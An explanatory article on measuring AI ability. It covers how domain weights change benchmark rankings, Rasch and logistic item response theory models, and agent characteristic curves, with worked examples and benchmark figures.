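# Difficulty-weighted ability measures and item response theory for AI systems

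## Adding up scores over domains, and measuring by difficulty instead

Difficulty-based measures of ability rate an AI system by how hard a task can be before the system fails at it. They come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, and mainly from item response theory, a family of statistical models that use a single table of right and wrong answers to estimate both each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Researchers more commonly score an AI system by testing it in many subjects and adding up the results. To do this, they must decide how much each subject counts, and some use difficulty instead, hoping to avoid that decision.

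An *agent* is anything that takes a test, such as a program, a language model, a person or an animal. An *item* is a single question or task whose outcome an examiner can score. A *domain* is a group of items that the examiner treats as one subject area, such as coding or route planning. The *domain weight* is the share of the total score that a domain receives. Someone may set that share explicitly, or it may follow from the number of items in the domain.

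### Why a total needs weights

The usual total is a weighted average. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, write the score of agent $j$ as

$$\sum_i w_i R_{j,i}$$

where $R_{j,i}$ is the agent's result on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that item. A domain's weight is the sum of the weights of its items. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, reads the weights as probabilities: the score is then the success to expect on a task drawn at random, and the weights state which tasks are likely to turn up. On either reading there is no total without weights. Leaving them out of the formula gives every item the same weight, so that each domain counts in proportion to its size.

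The units in which tasks are scored can also act as weights. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second dominates the sum. Hernández-Orallo notes that this need not be a mistake, for instance when both scores are in euros. Otherwise someone has to rescale the results, and the rescaling acts as a weight. Two other summaries, an agent's worst and best results over all tasks, have no weights in their formulas, but they still need results in comparable units, and each is only the result on a single task.

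In an invented example, a test has two domains, number series and route planning. Each domain has ten levels of difficulty, with the same number of items at every level. Agent A solves every series item up to level 9 and every planning item up to level 4, but nothing harder. Agent B solves every item up to level 6 in both domains, but nothing harder. Now suppose the examiner splits planning into two domains, say routes by road and routes inside buildings, and both agents do as well on each half as they did on the whole.

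| | Number series | Route planning | Total, two equal domains | Total, planning as two domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 40% | 65 | 56.7 |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |

Agent A leads by five points in one total and trails by more than three in the other, although each agent's answers are the same in both. If $w$ is the weight of number series, A's total is $90w + 40(1-w)$, or $40 + 50w$, while B's is 60 for any $w$. A therefore leads exactly when number series make up more than 40% of the test, and the agents' answers provide no basis for deciding whether they should.

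The same thing happens with real scores. *Dual Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that act on what they see, tests ten models on 1,088 items from four domains: physical, digital, social and scientific. The main index weights every item equally, which gives the physical domain 48.16% of the total and the scientific domain 10.02%. These shares reflect the number of items in each domain, and the designers don't claim that they reflect importance. Weighting the four domains equally instead moves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second and Qwen 3.8 Max from fourth to sixth.

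The category scores explain the move. Navigation has 282 items, over a quarter of the test, and DeepSeek scores 23.1 on them, while Qwen scores 36.2. DeepSeek does far better in the small domains. For example, it scores 43.9 on one group of social items about governing water, soil and climate resources, where no other model scores above 13.

GPT 6 Astra comes first by about ten points under both weighting schemes. The scores below it are closer, with second and sixth place less than two and a half points apart in the main index, and *Dual Exam* warns that changes of rank at this scale do not establish statistical significance. Astra would also lose its lead if the social items were weighted heavily enough, since Seed 2.1 Pro scores 28.7 on them and Astra scores 18.8.

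### Equal weights are also a choice

Many test designers respond by giving every domain the same weight. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing business tasks, weights its six occupational domains equally, on the grounds that an agent ready for production must be competent in all of them. The human resources domain has 11 tasks and the procurement and operations domain has 23, so one human resources task affects the total about twice as much as one procurement task. Equal weighting is reasonable for an employer who needs all six domains, but it doesn't settle where one domain ends and the next begins, and that decision reversed the order of agents A and B.

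*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example of adding up scores over domains. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Two of the ten domains are long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 gets 0 points out of 10, and long-term memory retrieval, where it gets 4. Hernández-Orallo reproduces a version of the theory that treats storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. If the two domains were merged and the resulting nine weighted equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%.

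Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations. They add that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would not show up in the total. They recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores alongside the overall score.

Changing the kind of average does not help much either. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a reply to that proposal, works through several means over the same ten domains. One is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a score near zero in one domain sharply lowers the result. That deals with the amnesia, but the formula still contains weights. In the invented example, a geometric mean with equal weights ties the two agents, since the square root of 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.6, and giving either domain slightly more weight then determines which agent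 ranks higher.

Companies that publish rankings make the same decisions in more detail. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for 25% of the index, and each test within it has its own weight. A science test with 40 questions carries 10% of the index, and a test of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions carries 15%, so one question in the science test counts about fifty times as much as one in the factual knowledge test. There may be good reasons for this, but they depend on the purpose of the index and can't be found in the models' answers.

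The choice of weights matters more when agents' abilities are uneven across domains. *ReLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Chinese language models, recomputes the ranking under several sets of weights and finds that models' positions are highly sensitive to the choice. It notes that any sensible weights would give nearly the same order if one underlying factor governed success in every domain. According to the paper, traditional benchmarks come close to that condition.

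*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) recounts that people who do well on some cognitive tasks usually do well on others, and that this correlation led psychologists to posit a general factor of intelligence. An IQ score still depends on the mix of tasks in the test, though, and for agents with abilities as uneven as A's, the mix can decide the outcome.

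### Asking how hard a task can be

The alternative is to measure how hard a task can get before the agent fails. In a high-jump competition, for example, the result is the highest bar a jumper clears, and clearing a low bar many times adds nothing.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use difficulty to put the items in order. They explicitly reject giving hard items more points, since that would only be one more set of weights. One expects an agent to succeed on the easy items and fail on the hard ones, and an agent that did the opposite would be very odd. Their example is a pocket calculator, which is a general multiplier because it fails only when the numbers are too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be a general multiplier. Similarly, an agent might be good at almost everything up to some level of difficulty, even in a very broad class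 of problems where nobody could be good at everything.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike already distinguished three quantities in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927). *From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) opens with this passage. *Altitude* is the difficulty at which a person succeeds on a given percentage of tasks. *Width* is the percentage of tasks the person solves at a given altitude, or the average of that percentage over several altitudes. *Area* is the total number of tasks solved, or that number as a share of the whole list.

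Agent B has a simple profile in these terms. Its width is 100% at every level up to 6 and zero above, its altitude is 6, and its area is 60%. When every level has equally many items, area is just the average width over all the levels. When the levels differ in size, the two come apart, and this is where altitude has an advantage. Suppose the examiner doubles the number of items at levels 1 to 3. B now solves nine thirteenths of the list, and its area jumps from 60% to 69%, though B is no more capable than before. Its altitude is still 6. An ordinary benchmark total is an area, and so it inherits this dependence on how many easy items the designers happened to include. (Agent A is a harder case, since between levels 5 and 9 it solves all the series and none of the planning.)

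Some current tests fall between the two approaches. *SO-Arena* (2026) sorts the items in some domains into difficulty tiers, counts only the hardest tiers, and then averages over domains with equal weights, so difficulty affects which items count but not how the scores are combined.

### Measuring tasks and measuring abilities

The two ways of scoring serve different purposes, which Hernández-Orallo calls task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation. The journal version of that survey, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence: from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), takes its subtitle from this distinction. Task-oriented evaluation suits a system built for a known job and requires no theory of ability. To evaluate a machine that plans delivery routes, one tests it on delivery routes and gives more weight to those that are frequent or expensive for the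 business.

Ability-oriented evaluation is for systems, such as assistants or household robots, that people will use for tasks the designers never saw. An ability, on this account, is a property of an agent that lets it perform well over a range of tasks. It is usually necessary but not sufficient for a task, as spatial ability is for driving a car. An ability cannot be observed directly, so an examiner has to form a concept of it and then find test items that require it.

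A high total score is weak evidence of an ability when an agent can reach it by handling each type of question separately. Hernández-Orallo describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003. They had looked at some common types of IQ question beforehand and wrote a separate routine for each. The program averaged about 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average, but Sanghi and Dowe insisted that it was not intelligent.

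*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, restates the distinction between the two purposes but objects that it does not map neatly onto such systems in practice. The paper warns that testers who rely on tasks alone end up recording isolated successes and miss the competences that help a system cope when conditions change. The objection seems right, most obviously for present-day language models, which people buy for particular jobs but judge as general systems.

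Measuring by difficulty appeals especially to people who define intelligence by breadth, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did when they called it "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Hernández-Orallo observes that an agent can raise its average over many environments by specialising in one group of them. Success on everything up to some difficulty, however, looks like breadth.

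Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that two agents with the same average score may differ completely, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. An average also changes arbitrarily with the choice of tasks. They claim that a measure based on how success falls off as tasks get harder stays the same when someone relabels the tasks or changes their mix.

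The measure then depends on how items are ordered by difficulty, and researchers have found four ways to set that order. They can compute difficulty from the item itself, as the complexity of its simplest solution. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this to grade items that no existing system can solve. They can infer difficulty from which agents in a sample succeed, as item response theory does. They can use the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Or they can use a written rubric to rate how much of each capability an item demands.

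The example of agents A and B needed none of this work because it assumed that a planning item at level 6 is as hard as a series item at level 6. Designers of a real test have to justify that equivalence. The question is whether any of the four methods can justify it without reintroducing domain weights. If none can, measuring by difficulty only moves the arbitrary choice of weights into the making of the scale.

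## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the abilities of agents and the difficulties of items together, on one scale. The examiner fits a statistical model to a table of results with a row for each agent, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Nobody has to judge in advance whether a planning item at level 6 is as hard as a number series item at level 6. The method works only under certain assumptions about how success depends on ability, and its ability estimates differ from what many people expect of a method based on difficulty.

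### The three logistic models

The simplest model carries the name of Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who published it in 1960. It gives each agent $j$ one number, its ability $\theta_j$, and each item $i$ one number, its difficulty $b_i$. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_i(\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

Here $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The formula converts any difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two are equal, the probability is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent of ability 1 succeeds on an item of difficulty 0 with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

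If one plots this probability against ability for a single item, the result is an S-shaped curve, the *item characteristic curve*. In the Rasch model every item has a curve of the same shape, and harder items have theirs further to the right. The two-parameter model lets the curves differ in steepness as well, by giving each item a *discrimination* $a_i$:

$$p_i(\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

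With a discrimination of 2, the agent in the example succeeds with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73, and an agent equally far below the item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.12 instead of 0.27. The Rasch model is the special case in which every $a_i$ is 1, so it is also called the one-parameter model.

On a multiple-choice test even a hopeless agent gets some answers right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a floor $c_i$, the chance of success at very low ability:

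$$p_i(\theta_j)=c_i+(1-c_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

With a floor of 0.25, the agent's chance rises again, to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 0.91. The difficulty $b_i$ is now the ability at which the chance is halfway between the floor and 1, which here is 62.5%. For questions with four options, the estimated floor is usually slightly below one quarter, the chance of a random guess being right, according to van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*. Test designers can drop the floor when guessing has no realistic chance of success, as the US national school assessment does for short written answers, according to NCES's *The Two-Parameter Logistic Model*.

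Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, defines these probabilities over test-takers: $p_i(\theta)$ is the chance that someone picked at random from all those with ability $\theta$ succeeds on item $i$. This reading is useful for AI systems because, as Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science*, a language model often gives the same answer every time once its operator turns off random sampling. The 0.73 would then be the share of agents at ability 1 that solve the item, though any one of them might solve it always or never.

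### Fitting a model to the table

To fit one of these models, the examiner looks for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table most probable. The *likelihood* of a given set of abilities and item parameters is the probability of the table under those values. It is the product of one factor per cell, $p_i(\theta_j)$ for a success and $1-p_i(\theta_j)$ for a failure.

Estimating the abilities would be easy if the difficulties and discriminations were known, and estimating the difficulties and discriminations would be easy if the abilities were known. When neither is known, Birnbaum's method alternates between the two, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe its steps for AI benchmarks. The examiner starts with rough abilities, such as each agent's number of correct answers, and finds the item parameters that fit them best. The examiner then treats those parameters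 as true to find better abilities, and repeats the two steps until the fit is good enough. By 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord had used a procedure of this kind on 3,000 people and 90 items.

Van der Linden recalls that programs for joint estimation sometimes failed to converge, possibly because every new test-taker adds another unknown ability. A common alternative, which Bock and Lieberman proposed in 1970, treats test-takers as random draws from a distribution of ability. The examiner averages over that distribution to estimate the item parameters alone, then estimates the abilities. If this second step uses maximum likelihood, an agent that solves every item gets no finite estimate, because a perfect record keeps becoming more probable as ability rises. Also using a distribution of ability in this step pulls the estimate back towards the average.

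### What the models assume

Multiplying the factors together is valid only under *local independence*, which means that among agents of the same ability, success on one item does not make success on another more or less likely. Ten questions about one passage violate this assumption, since an agent that misreads the passage may miss all ten. If the examiner counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence, the ability estimate will look more precise than it is. The usual remedy is to score such a group as a single unit, which psychometricians call a testlet.

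The models also assume *monotonicity*, meaning that the chance of success on an item rises with ability. An item's fitted discrimination can be negative, in which case more able agents do worse on it. This could happen because the answer key is wrong or because the question contains a trap that only capable agents notice.

Finally, all three models assume that a single number, $\theta_j$, can describe an agent's ability. This fails if number series and planning require different abilities, as seems to be the case for agents A and B in the invented example. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that this assumption should be carefully checked before anyone applies such models to AI benchmarks. A later section covers the evidence on whether it holds.

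### A scale without a natural zero or unit

If one adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, no probability changes, because the models use only the differences. In the two- and three-parameter models one can also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the discriminations. The data therefore fix the scale only up to a shift and a stretch, and someone has to choose the zero and the unit. A common choice gives the abilities of the tested agents an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (In the Rasch model only the shift is free, since setting every discrimination to 1 already chooses the unit.)

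Under that convention, an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the agents tested. If testers add twenty weak systems to the table, the strong systems' ability values change even though the systems themselves have not. Van der Linden gives the example of a person who is among the most able participants in one study and among the least able in another. That person's ability would correctly be positive in the first study and negative in the second.

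The shape of the curve is partly a convention too. Van der Linden rewrites the Rasch model in four ways, with curves that look nothing alike, and all four fit the same answers equally well. Every such rewriting preserves the order of the abilities, each test-taker's percentile rank within a group, and each test-taker's chance of success on each item. So the model doesn't support saying that one system is twice as able as another. According to Birnbaum, any rising curve is acceptable for one item on its own, because choosing it defines the ability scale. But once it is chosen, the curves of all the other items become claims that the data can refute.

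### Harder items do not earn extra credit

In IRT, agents that solve the hardest items tend to get high ability estimates because they usually solve the rest as well, not because the method gives more credit for harder items, as people often think. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo come close to this mistake when they write that respondents who tend to solve the most difficult items will get high ability values.

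Suppose we know from earlier results that four items have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Agent P solves the two easiest and agent Q solves the two hardest.

| Difficulty | Agent P | Agent Q | Chance of success at ability 0.5 (Rasch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

In the Rasch model, the most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. Both agents have two successes, and the expected number is two at an ability of 0.5, so both get an estimate of 0.5.

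P's answers are much more probable than Q's, though. An agent of ability 0.5 produces P's pattern 26% of the time and Q's less than half a percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^4$, or about 55, at every ability, so the pattern has no effect on the ability estimate. An examiner who sees Q's answers has good reason to wonder whether the difficulties are right, or whether Q had seen the hard questions before, but no reason within the model to rate Q above or below P.

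The algebra is short, and it covers the two-parameter model at the same time. Write $R_i$ for an agent's result on item $i$, 1 or 0. The probability of its whole pattern of answers is

$$\Big[\prod_i \big(1-p_i(\theta)\big)\Big]\times e^{\theta\sum_i a_iR_i}\times e^{-\sum_i a_ib_iR_i}$$

The first factor is the same for every agent that took these items. The last contains the difficulties and the answers but not the ability, so it makes some patterns of answers rarer than others without favouring any value of $\theta$. Only the middle factor contains both the ability and the answers, and the answers appear there as the weighted total $\sum_i a_iR_i$. Statisticians call this total *sufficient* because, once it is known, the individual answers give no further information about the ability. In the Rasch model every $a_i$ is 1, so the weighted total is the number of correct answers. *Why Fuss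 about Statistical Sufficiency?* quotes Rasch as writing that the best estimate of a person's ability "can be derived from his raw score only".

*Item response theory*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that in the Rasch model the number of agents that solve an item is likewise a sufficient statistic for the item's difficulty.

### Discriminations as weights

In the two-parameter model, each item's weight is its discrimination, $a_i$. Birnbaum stresses that the resulting score "does not depend on the difficulty parameters". The most likely ability is the one at which the expected weighted total, $\sum_i a_ip_i(\theta)$, equals the weighted total the agent got.

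If the two hard items have a discrimination of 2 and the two easy ones a discrimination of 1, P now scores 2 out of a possible 6 and Q scores 4, which gives ability estimates of about 0.45 and 1.65. Q's advantage comes from the hard items' higher discrimination, not their difficulty. If the easy items had the higher discrimination instead, P's estimate would be higher.

| Discriminations, from easiest item to hardest | Ability of P | Ability of Q |
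|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.55 | −0.65 |

In the last row, the agent that solved the two hardest items ranks more than one unit below the agent that solved the two easiest. The difficulties are the same in all three rows, but how strongly each result bears on ability changes. With a discrimination of 2, an agent of ability 0.5 solves the easiest item 95% of the time, so failing it is strong evidence against an ability that high. In Birnbaum's more extreme example, the discriminations are 100, 100, 1 and 1, and the last two items only break ties.

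Both models therefore weight domains implicitly. The Rasch model weights each domain by its number of items, as an unweighted total does. Agents that took the same items rank in the same order by ability as by raw score, so agent A, with 65% on the original test, would still rank above agent B, with 60%. The two-parameter model weights each domain by the sum of its items' discriminations.

Discriminations differ in practice. Birnbaum cites five language tests that 3,805 people took. The correlations between success on an item and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67 even after he set aside the most extreme tenth of the items, and that range is far too wide to be chance. Van der Linden describes a questionnaire that measures students' height with statements such as "I bump my head quite often". Its estimated discriminations ranged from 0.36 to 2.94, so agreeing with the most discriminating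 statement counted about eight times as much as agreeing with the least discriminating one.

Psychometricians disagree about what to do when this happens. Truong and Koyejo describe a Rasch school that would throw out the items that do not fit, on the grounds that they do not measure the same thing as the others. Its main argument is that comparisons between agents in the Rasch model do not depend on the item. An agent whose ability is one unit higher has *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) 2.7 times as high on every item. Unequal discriminations destroy this property and also make the curves cross. For example, an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2 is harder than one with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 for agents below ability 1, and easier for agents above it. Which item is harder then depends on the agent, which makes it awkward to measure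 ability by how hard a task an agent can do.

The other school replies that a model should describe the data, and that throwing items out wastes information. Van der Linden rejects the claim that Rasch abilities form a uniquely privileged scale, but notes that the simpler Rasch model can be safer for small datasets because a flexible model will fit chance patterns in the data. Many AI benchmarks have small datasets. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks, but the collection described in *Data*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, includes published WebArena results for only 14 systems.

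### What difficulty does for precision

Difficulty decides where on the scale an item is useful. A task that every agent in the sample solves cannot separate them, and neither can a task that they all fail. The *information* of an item makes this exact. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I_i(\theta)=a_i^2\,p_i(\theta)\,\big(1-p_i(\theta)\big)$$

and it is largest where the chance of success is one half, that is, for agents whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The information of a test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

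For P and Q under the Rasch model, the sum at ability 0.5 is 0.77, so the standard error is about 1.1. Four items are too few to estimate anyone's ability precisely. A hundred Rasch items whose difficulty exactly matches an agent's ability contribute 0.25 each and reduce the standard error to 0.2. If the items are all three units too easy for the agent, each contributes only 0.045, and the examiner needs more than five times as many for the same precision. An adaptive test therefore chooses each new item to be as informative as possible at the current estimate of the agent's ability.

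### What a guessing floor changes

With a floor, no fixed set of weights is best for all agents. Birnbaum derives the best weight for each item at a given ability, which in the notation used here is

$$w_i(\theta)=\frac{a_i}{1+c_i\,e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

If $c_i$ is 0, the weight equals the discrimination. Otherwise, harder items get less weight, contrary to the popular belief. Suppose all discriminations are 1 and all floors are 0.25. For an agent of ability −1, an item of difficulty −1 has a weight of 0.8 and an item of difficulty 2 has a weight of 0.17, because a weak agent's success on a very hard item is probably luck. For a very able agent, both weights are close to 1.

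The raw total is then no longer a sufficient statistic, and P and Q get different ability estimates. With the same floors and discriminations, P's estimate falls from 0.5 to about 0.18. Q has no finite estimate, because its answers become more probable as its assumed ability decreases. In this model, the best explanation for Q solving the two hardest items and missing the two easiest is that it guessed both correct answers. An agent that guesses at everything produces this pattern 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for an agent of ability 0.5.

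Guessing also reduces precision. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, prove that a floor multiplies an item's information by $1-c_i/p_i(\theta)$. With a floor of 0.25, an item keeps 60% of its information for agents at its own level of difficulty, so a test needs 167 items to match the precision of 100 without a floor. For an agent three units below that level, the item keeps only about 12%. Peh and colleagues study job tests in which people may use an AI assistant, and their floor is the chance of passing with almost no effort or skill, for instance by handing in the assistant's answer unread. This floor can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and at 0.5 an item keeps a third of its information for agents at its own level of difficulty.

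The model rests on a crude account of guessing, in which an agent either knows the answer or picks at random. An unsure test-taker may instead rule out two options and choose between the others. Van der Linden accepts this criticism but still thinks a rough floor is better than assuming that nobody guesses on a test where guessing clearly happens.

### When agents take different items

The result for P and Q holds for agents that took the same items. When agents take different items, difficulty matters a great deal. Suppose one agent takes only the items at −1 and 0, another takes only the items at 1 and 2, and each solves one of its two. Both score 50%, but under the Rasch model the first agent's estimated ability is −0.5 and the second's is 1.5, because those are the abilities at which the expected score is one out of two. The items within each test still have equal weight, but their difficulties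 determine which ability a given total corresponds to.

AI testing produces many tables of this kind, because benchmarks grow and testers seldom retest old systems. *Data* gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with results for 72 models on 1,055 problems. Only 88.8% of the cells have an entry, because the older models were tested on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. If the later problems are harder, raw percentages make the older models look too strong, and a statistical model that estimates difficulty can correct for this.

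The correction needs some overlap in agents or items. If one group of agents takes only coding items and another takes only planning items, adding 5 to every ability and difficulty in just the planning half leaves every probability unchanged. Such data can't show whether the planning items are hard or the agents that took them are weak. To put the two halves on the same scale, some agents have to take both kinds of item, or some items have to appear in both tests. Otherwise, the examiner has to assume something about the groups, for example that they are equally able on average.

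## Agent characteristic curves: success as tasks get harder

Once every item has a difficulty, an examiner can turn the item characteristic curve round. Instead of following one item across agents of rising ability, the examiner follows one agent across items of rising difficulty and plots how often it succeeds. The result is the *agent characteristic curve*. Its height at difficulty $h$ is the agent's average result on the items of that difficulty:

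$$\psi_j(h)=\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i:\,h_i=h}R_{j,i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$ and $n_h$ is the number of items with difficulty $h$. If few items share the same difficulty, the examiner groups nearby difficulties into intervals.

The Rasch model gives agents P and Q from the four-item test the same ability, 0.5, but their curves are different. P's starts at 1 and drops to 0 halfway, while Q's starts at 0 and jumps to 1. The model can't represent this difference because it makes every agent's curve the mirror image of an item's curve and lets agents differ only in how far to the right their curves lie.

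The average at each difficulty still depends on how tasks of that difficulty are weighted. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, points out that an examiner who sorts tasks by difficulty no longer has to give every task a probability, but must still say how likely each task is among those of equal difficulty. The formula above weights them equally. In the example with number series and route planning, agent A's curve is at 1 up to level 4, at 0.5 from level 5 to level 9, and at 0 on level 10. From level 5 to level 9, the agent solves only the number series, which are half the items at each level. If planning counts as two domains, the curve falls to one third at those levels.

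### Midpoint, threshold and area

An examiner can summarise the curve by its midpoint, the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time. A stricter examiner may want the hardest level at which it still succeeds 80% of the time, and a third option is the area under the curve. For a logistic curve with position $\theta$ and slope $a$,

$$\psi(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{a(h-\theta)}}$$

the midpoint is $\theta$, and the agent succeeds with probability $q$ at difficulty $\theta-\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $\theta=4$ and $a=1$, the 80% point is 2.61. If the slope is only 0.5, the midpoint stays at 4 but the 80% point falls to 1.23. At 99% even the steeper curve gives −0.6, so on a scale that starts at zero no item is easy enough.

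The area from zero upwards is

$$\int_0^\infty\psi(h)\,dh=\frac{\ln(1+e^{a\theta})}{a}$$

because $-\ln(1+e^{a(\theta-h)})/a$ has $\psi(h)$ as its derivative and approaches 0 as $h$ grows. For $a=1$ and $\theta=4$ this is 4.02, almost the same as the midpoint. The curve is symmetric, so whatever it falls short of 1 to the left of $\theta$, it makes up above 0 to the right. The extra 0.02 appears because the scale stops at zero and cuts off the far end of the shortfall. For an agent close to zero the gap is larger: with $\theta=1$ the area is 1.31.

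Real curves are often ragged, with several midpoints or none. The area under them is still defined, so *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the measure of *capability*. Agent A's midpoint is at level 9 if number series make up slightly more than half of each level, and at level 4 if they make up slightly less, but its area changes gradually, as $4+5w$, where $w$ is the share of number series. The area still changes enough to reverse the ranking of A and B when the examiner splits planning in two, as happened with their totals.

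The area under the curve also depends on the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, notes that switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area, even though the items stay in the same order. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 6, and another solves 60% of the items at every difficulty up to 12. Their areas are 6 and 7.2. If the examiner replaces each difficulty $h$ with $\log_2(1+h)$, the areas become 2.8 and 2.2, and the order reverses. Ranking the agents by threshold points would give the same order on both scales. An area on an IRT scale, which has no natural zero or unit, therefore depends partly on convention.

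The area under the curve can also be infinite. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) observes that even a very simple agent can have some success at arbitrarily high difficulty if it happens to solve a single hard instance. On a test with four options per question, guessing adds 0.25 to the area for each additional unit of difficulty. The examiner then has to set a maximum difficulty or require more than an occasional success before counting an item as solved.

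### What "reliably solves" can mean

An agent with an 80% success rate at a given difficulty may solve each item on eight attempts out of ten, or it may always solve 80% of the items and never solve the rest. If users can check the answers, retrying helps them a lot in the first case but not at all in the second.

Hernández-Orallo separates the two by counting an item as *accomplished* only if the agent's expected success on it reaches a threshold, such as 70%. The curve shows the share of accomplished items. An agent that solves every item 75% of the time gets a height of 1, and an agent that always solves three quarters of the items and never solves the rest gets 0.75. If the threshold rises to 80%, the first agent's height drops to 0 and the second's stays at 0.75. The threshold is effectively part of the task, and the examiner needs several attempts at each item to apply it.

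Saying that an agent reliably solves tasks *up to* some difficulty suggests that it also solves easier ones. But if its curve is ragged, the agent may fail levels that are easier than the hardest one it passes. Researchers who study smell memory in rats define a rat's span as the number of correct choices in a row from the start, minus one, so a single early mistake ends the count. This rule works only if the curve stays at 1 and then drops. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed results for ten rats and up to 72 odours, and found that most rats' success hardly depended on how many odours they had to remember, which casts doubt on the idea of a fixed memory span.

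### When two curves cross

If one agent's curve lies above another's at every difficulty, the midpoint, any threshold and the area under the curve all rank the agents in the same order. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which of these measures is used. In this invented example, agent C has a steep logistic curve ($\theta=4$, $a=2$) and agent D has a shallow one ($\theta=5$, $a=0.5$).

| | Agent C | Agent D |
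|---|---|---|
| 50% point | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 80% point | 3.31 | 2.23 |
| Area up to difficulty 5 | 3.94 | 3.77 |
| Area with no upper limit | 4.00 | 5.16 |

The curves cross at difficulty 3.67, where both agents succeed 66% of the time. C ranks first at any success threshold above 66%, and D ranks first at any lower threshold. The ranking by area under the curve depends on the highest difficulty tested. Hernández-Orallo says of a similar pair that, even when the areas are equal, whether failing on easy tasks matters more than excelling on hard ones depends on what the examiner wants to know.

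In late 2025, two language models ranked in opposite orders at the 50% and 80% success levels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve and reads off the task lengths at which a model's predicted success rate is 50% and 80%. At 50%, the task length was 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At 80%, it was 32 minutes for the OpenAI model and only 27 minutes for Opus. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's explanation that Opus has a flatter curve.

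If both curves are logistic in the logarithm of time, those four numbers make them cross at about 46 minutes, where both models have a success rate near 75%. However, the evidence for which model is ahead at either the 50% or the 80% point is weak. METR's range for the OpenAI model's 50% point runs from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes the estimate for Opus, and the 80% points are only five minutes apart.

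### Generality

Ability describes how far an agent gets. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo add a number for how evenly it succeeds on the way, which they call *generality*:

$$\gamma_j=\frac{1}{\sum_h\big(\sigma_j^{[h]}\big)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^{[h]}$ is the standard deviation of agent $j$'s results on the items of difficulty $h$. If each result is either right or wrong, the variance at a level is $\psi_j(h)(1-\psi_j(h))$. This is zero if the agent solves all the items or none, and largest, at 0.25, if it solves half. Agent B solves everything up to level 6 and nothing above, so its generality is infinite. Agent A has five levels with a variance of 0.25, so its generality is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

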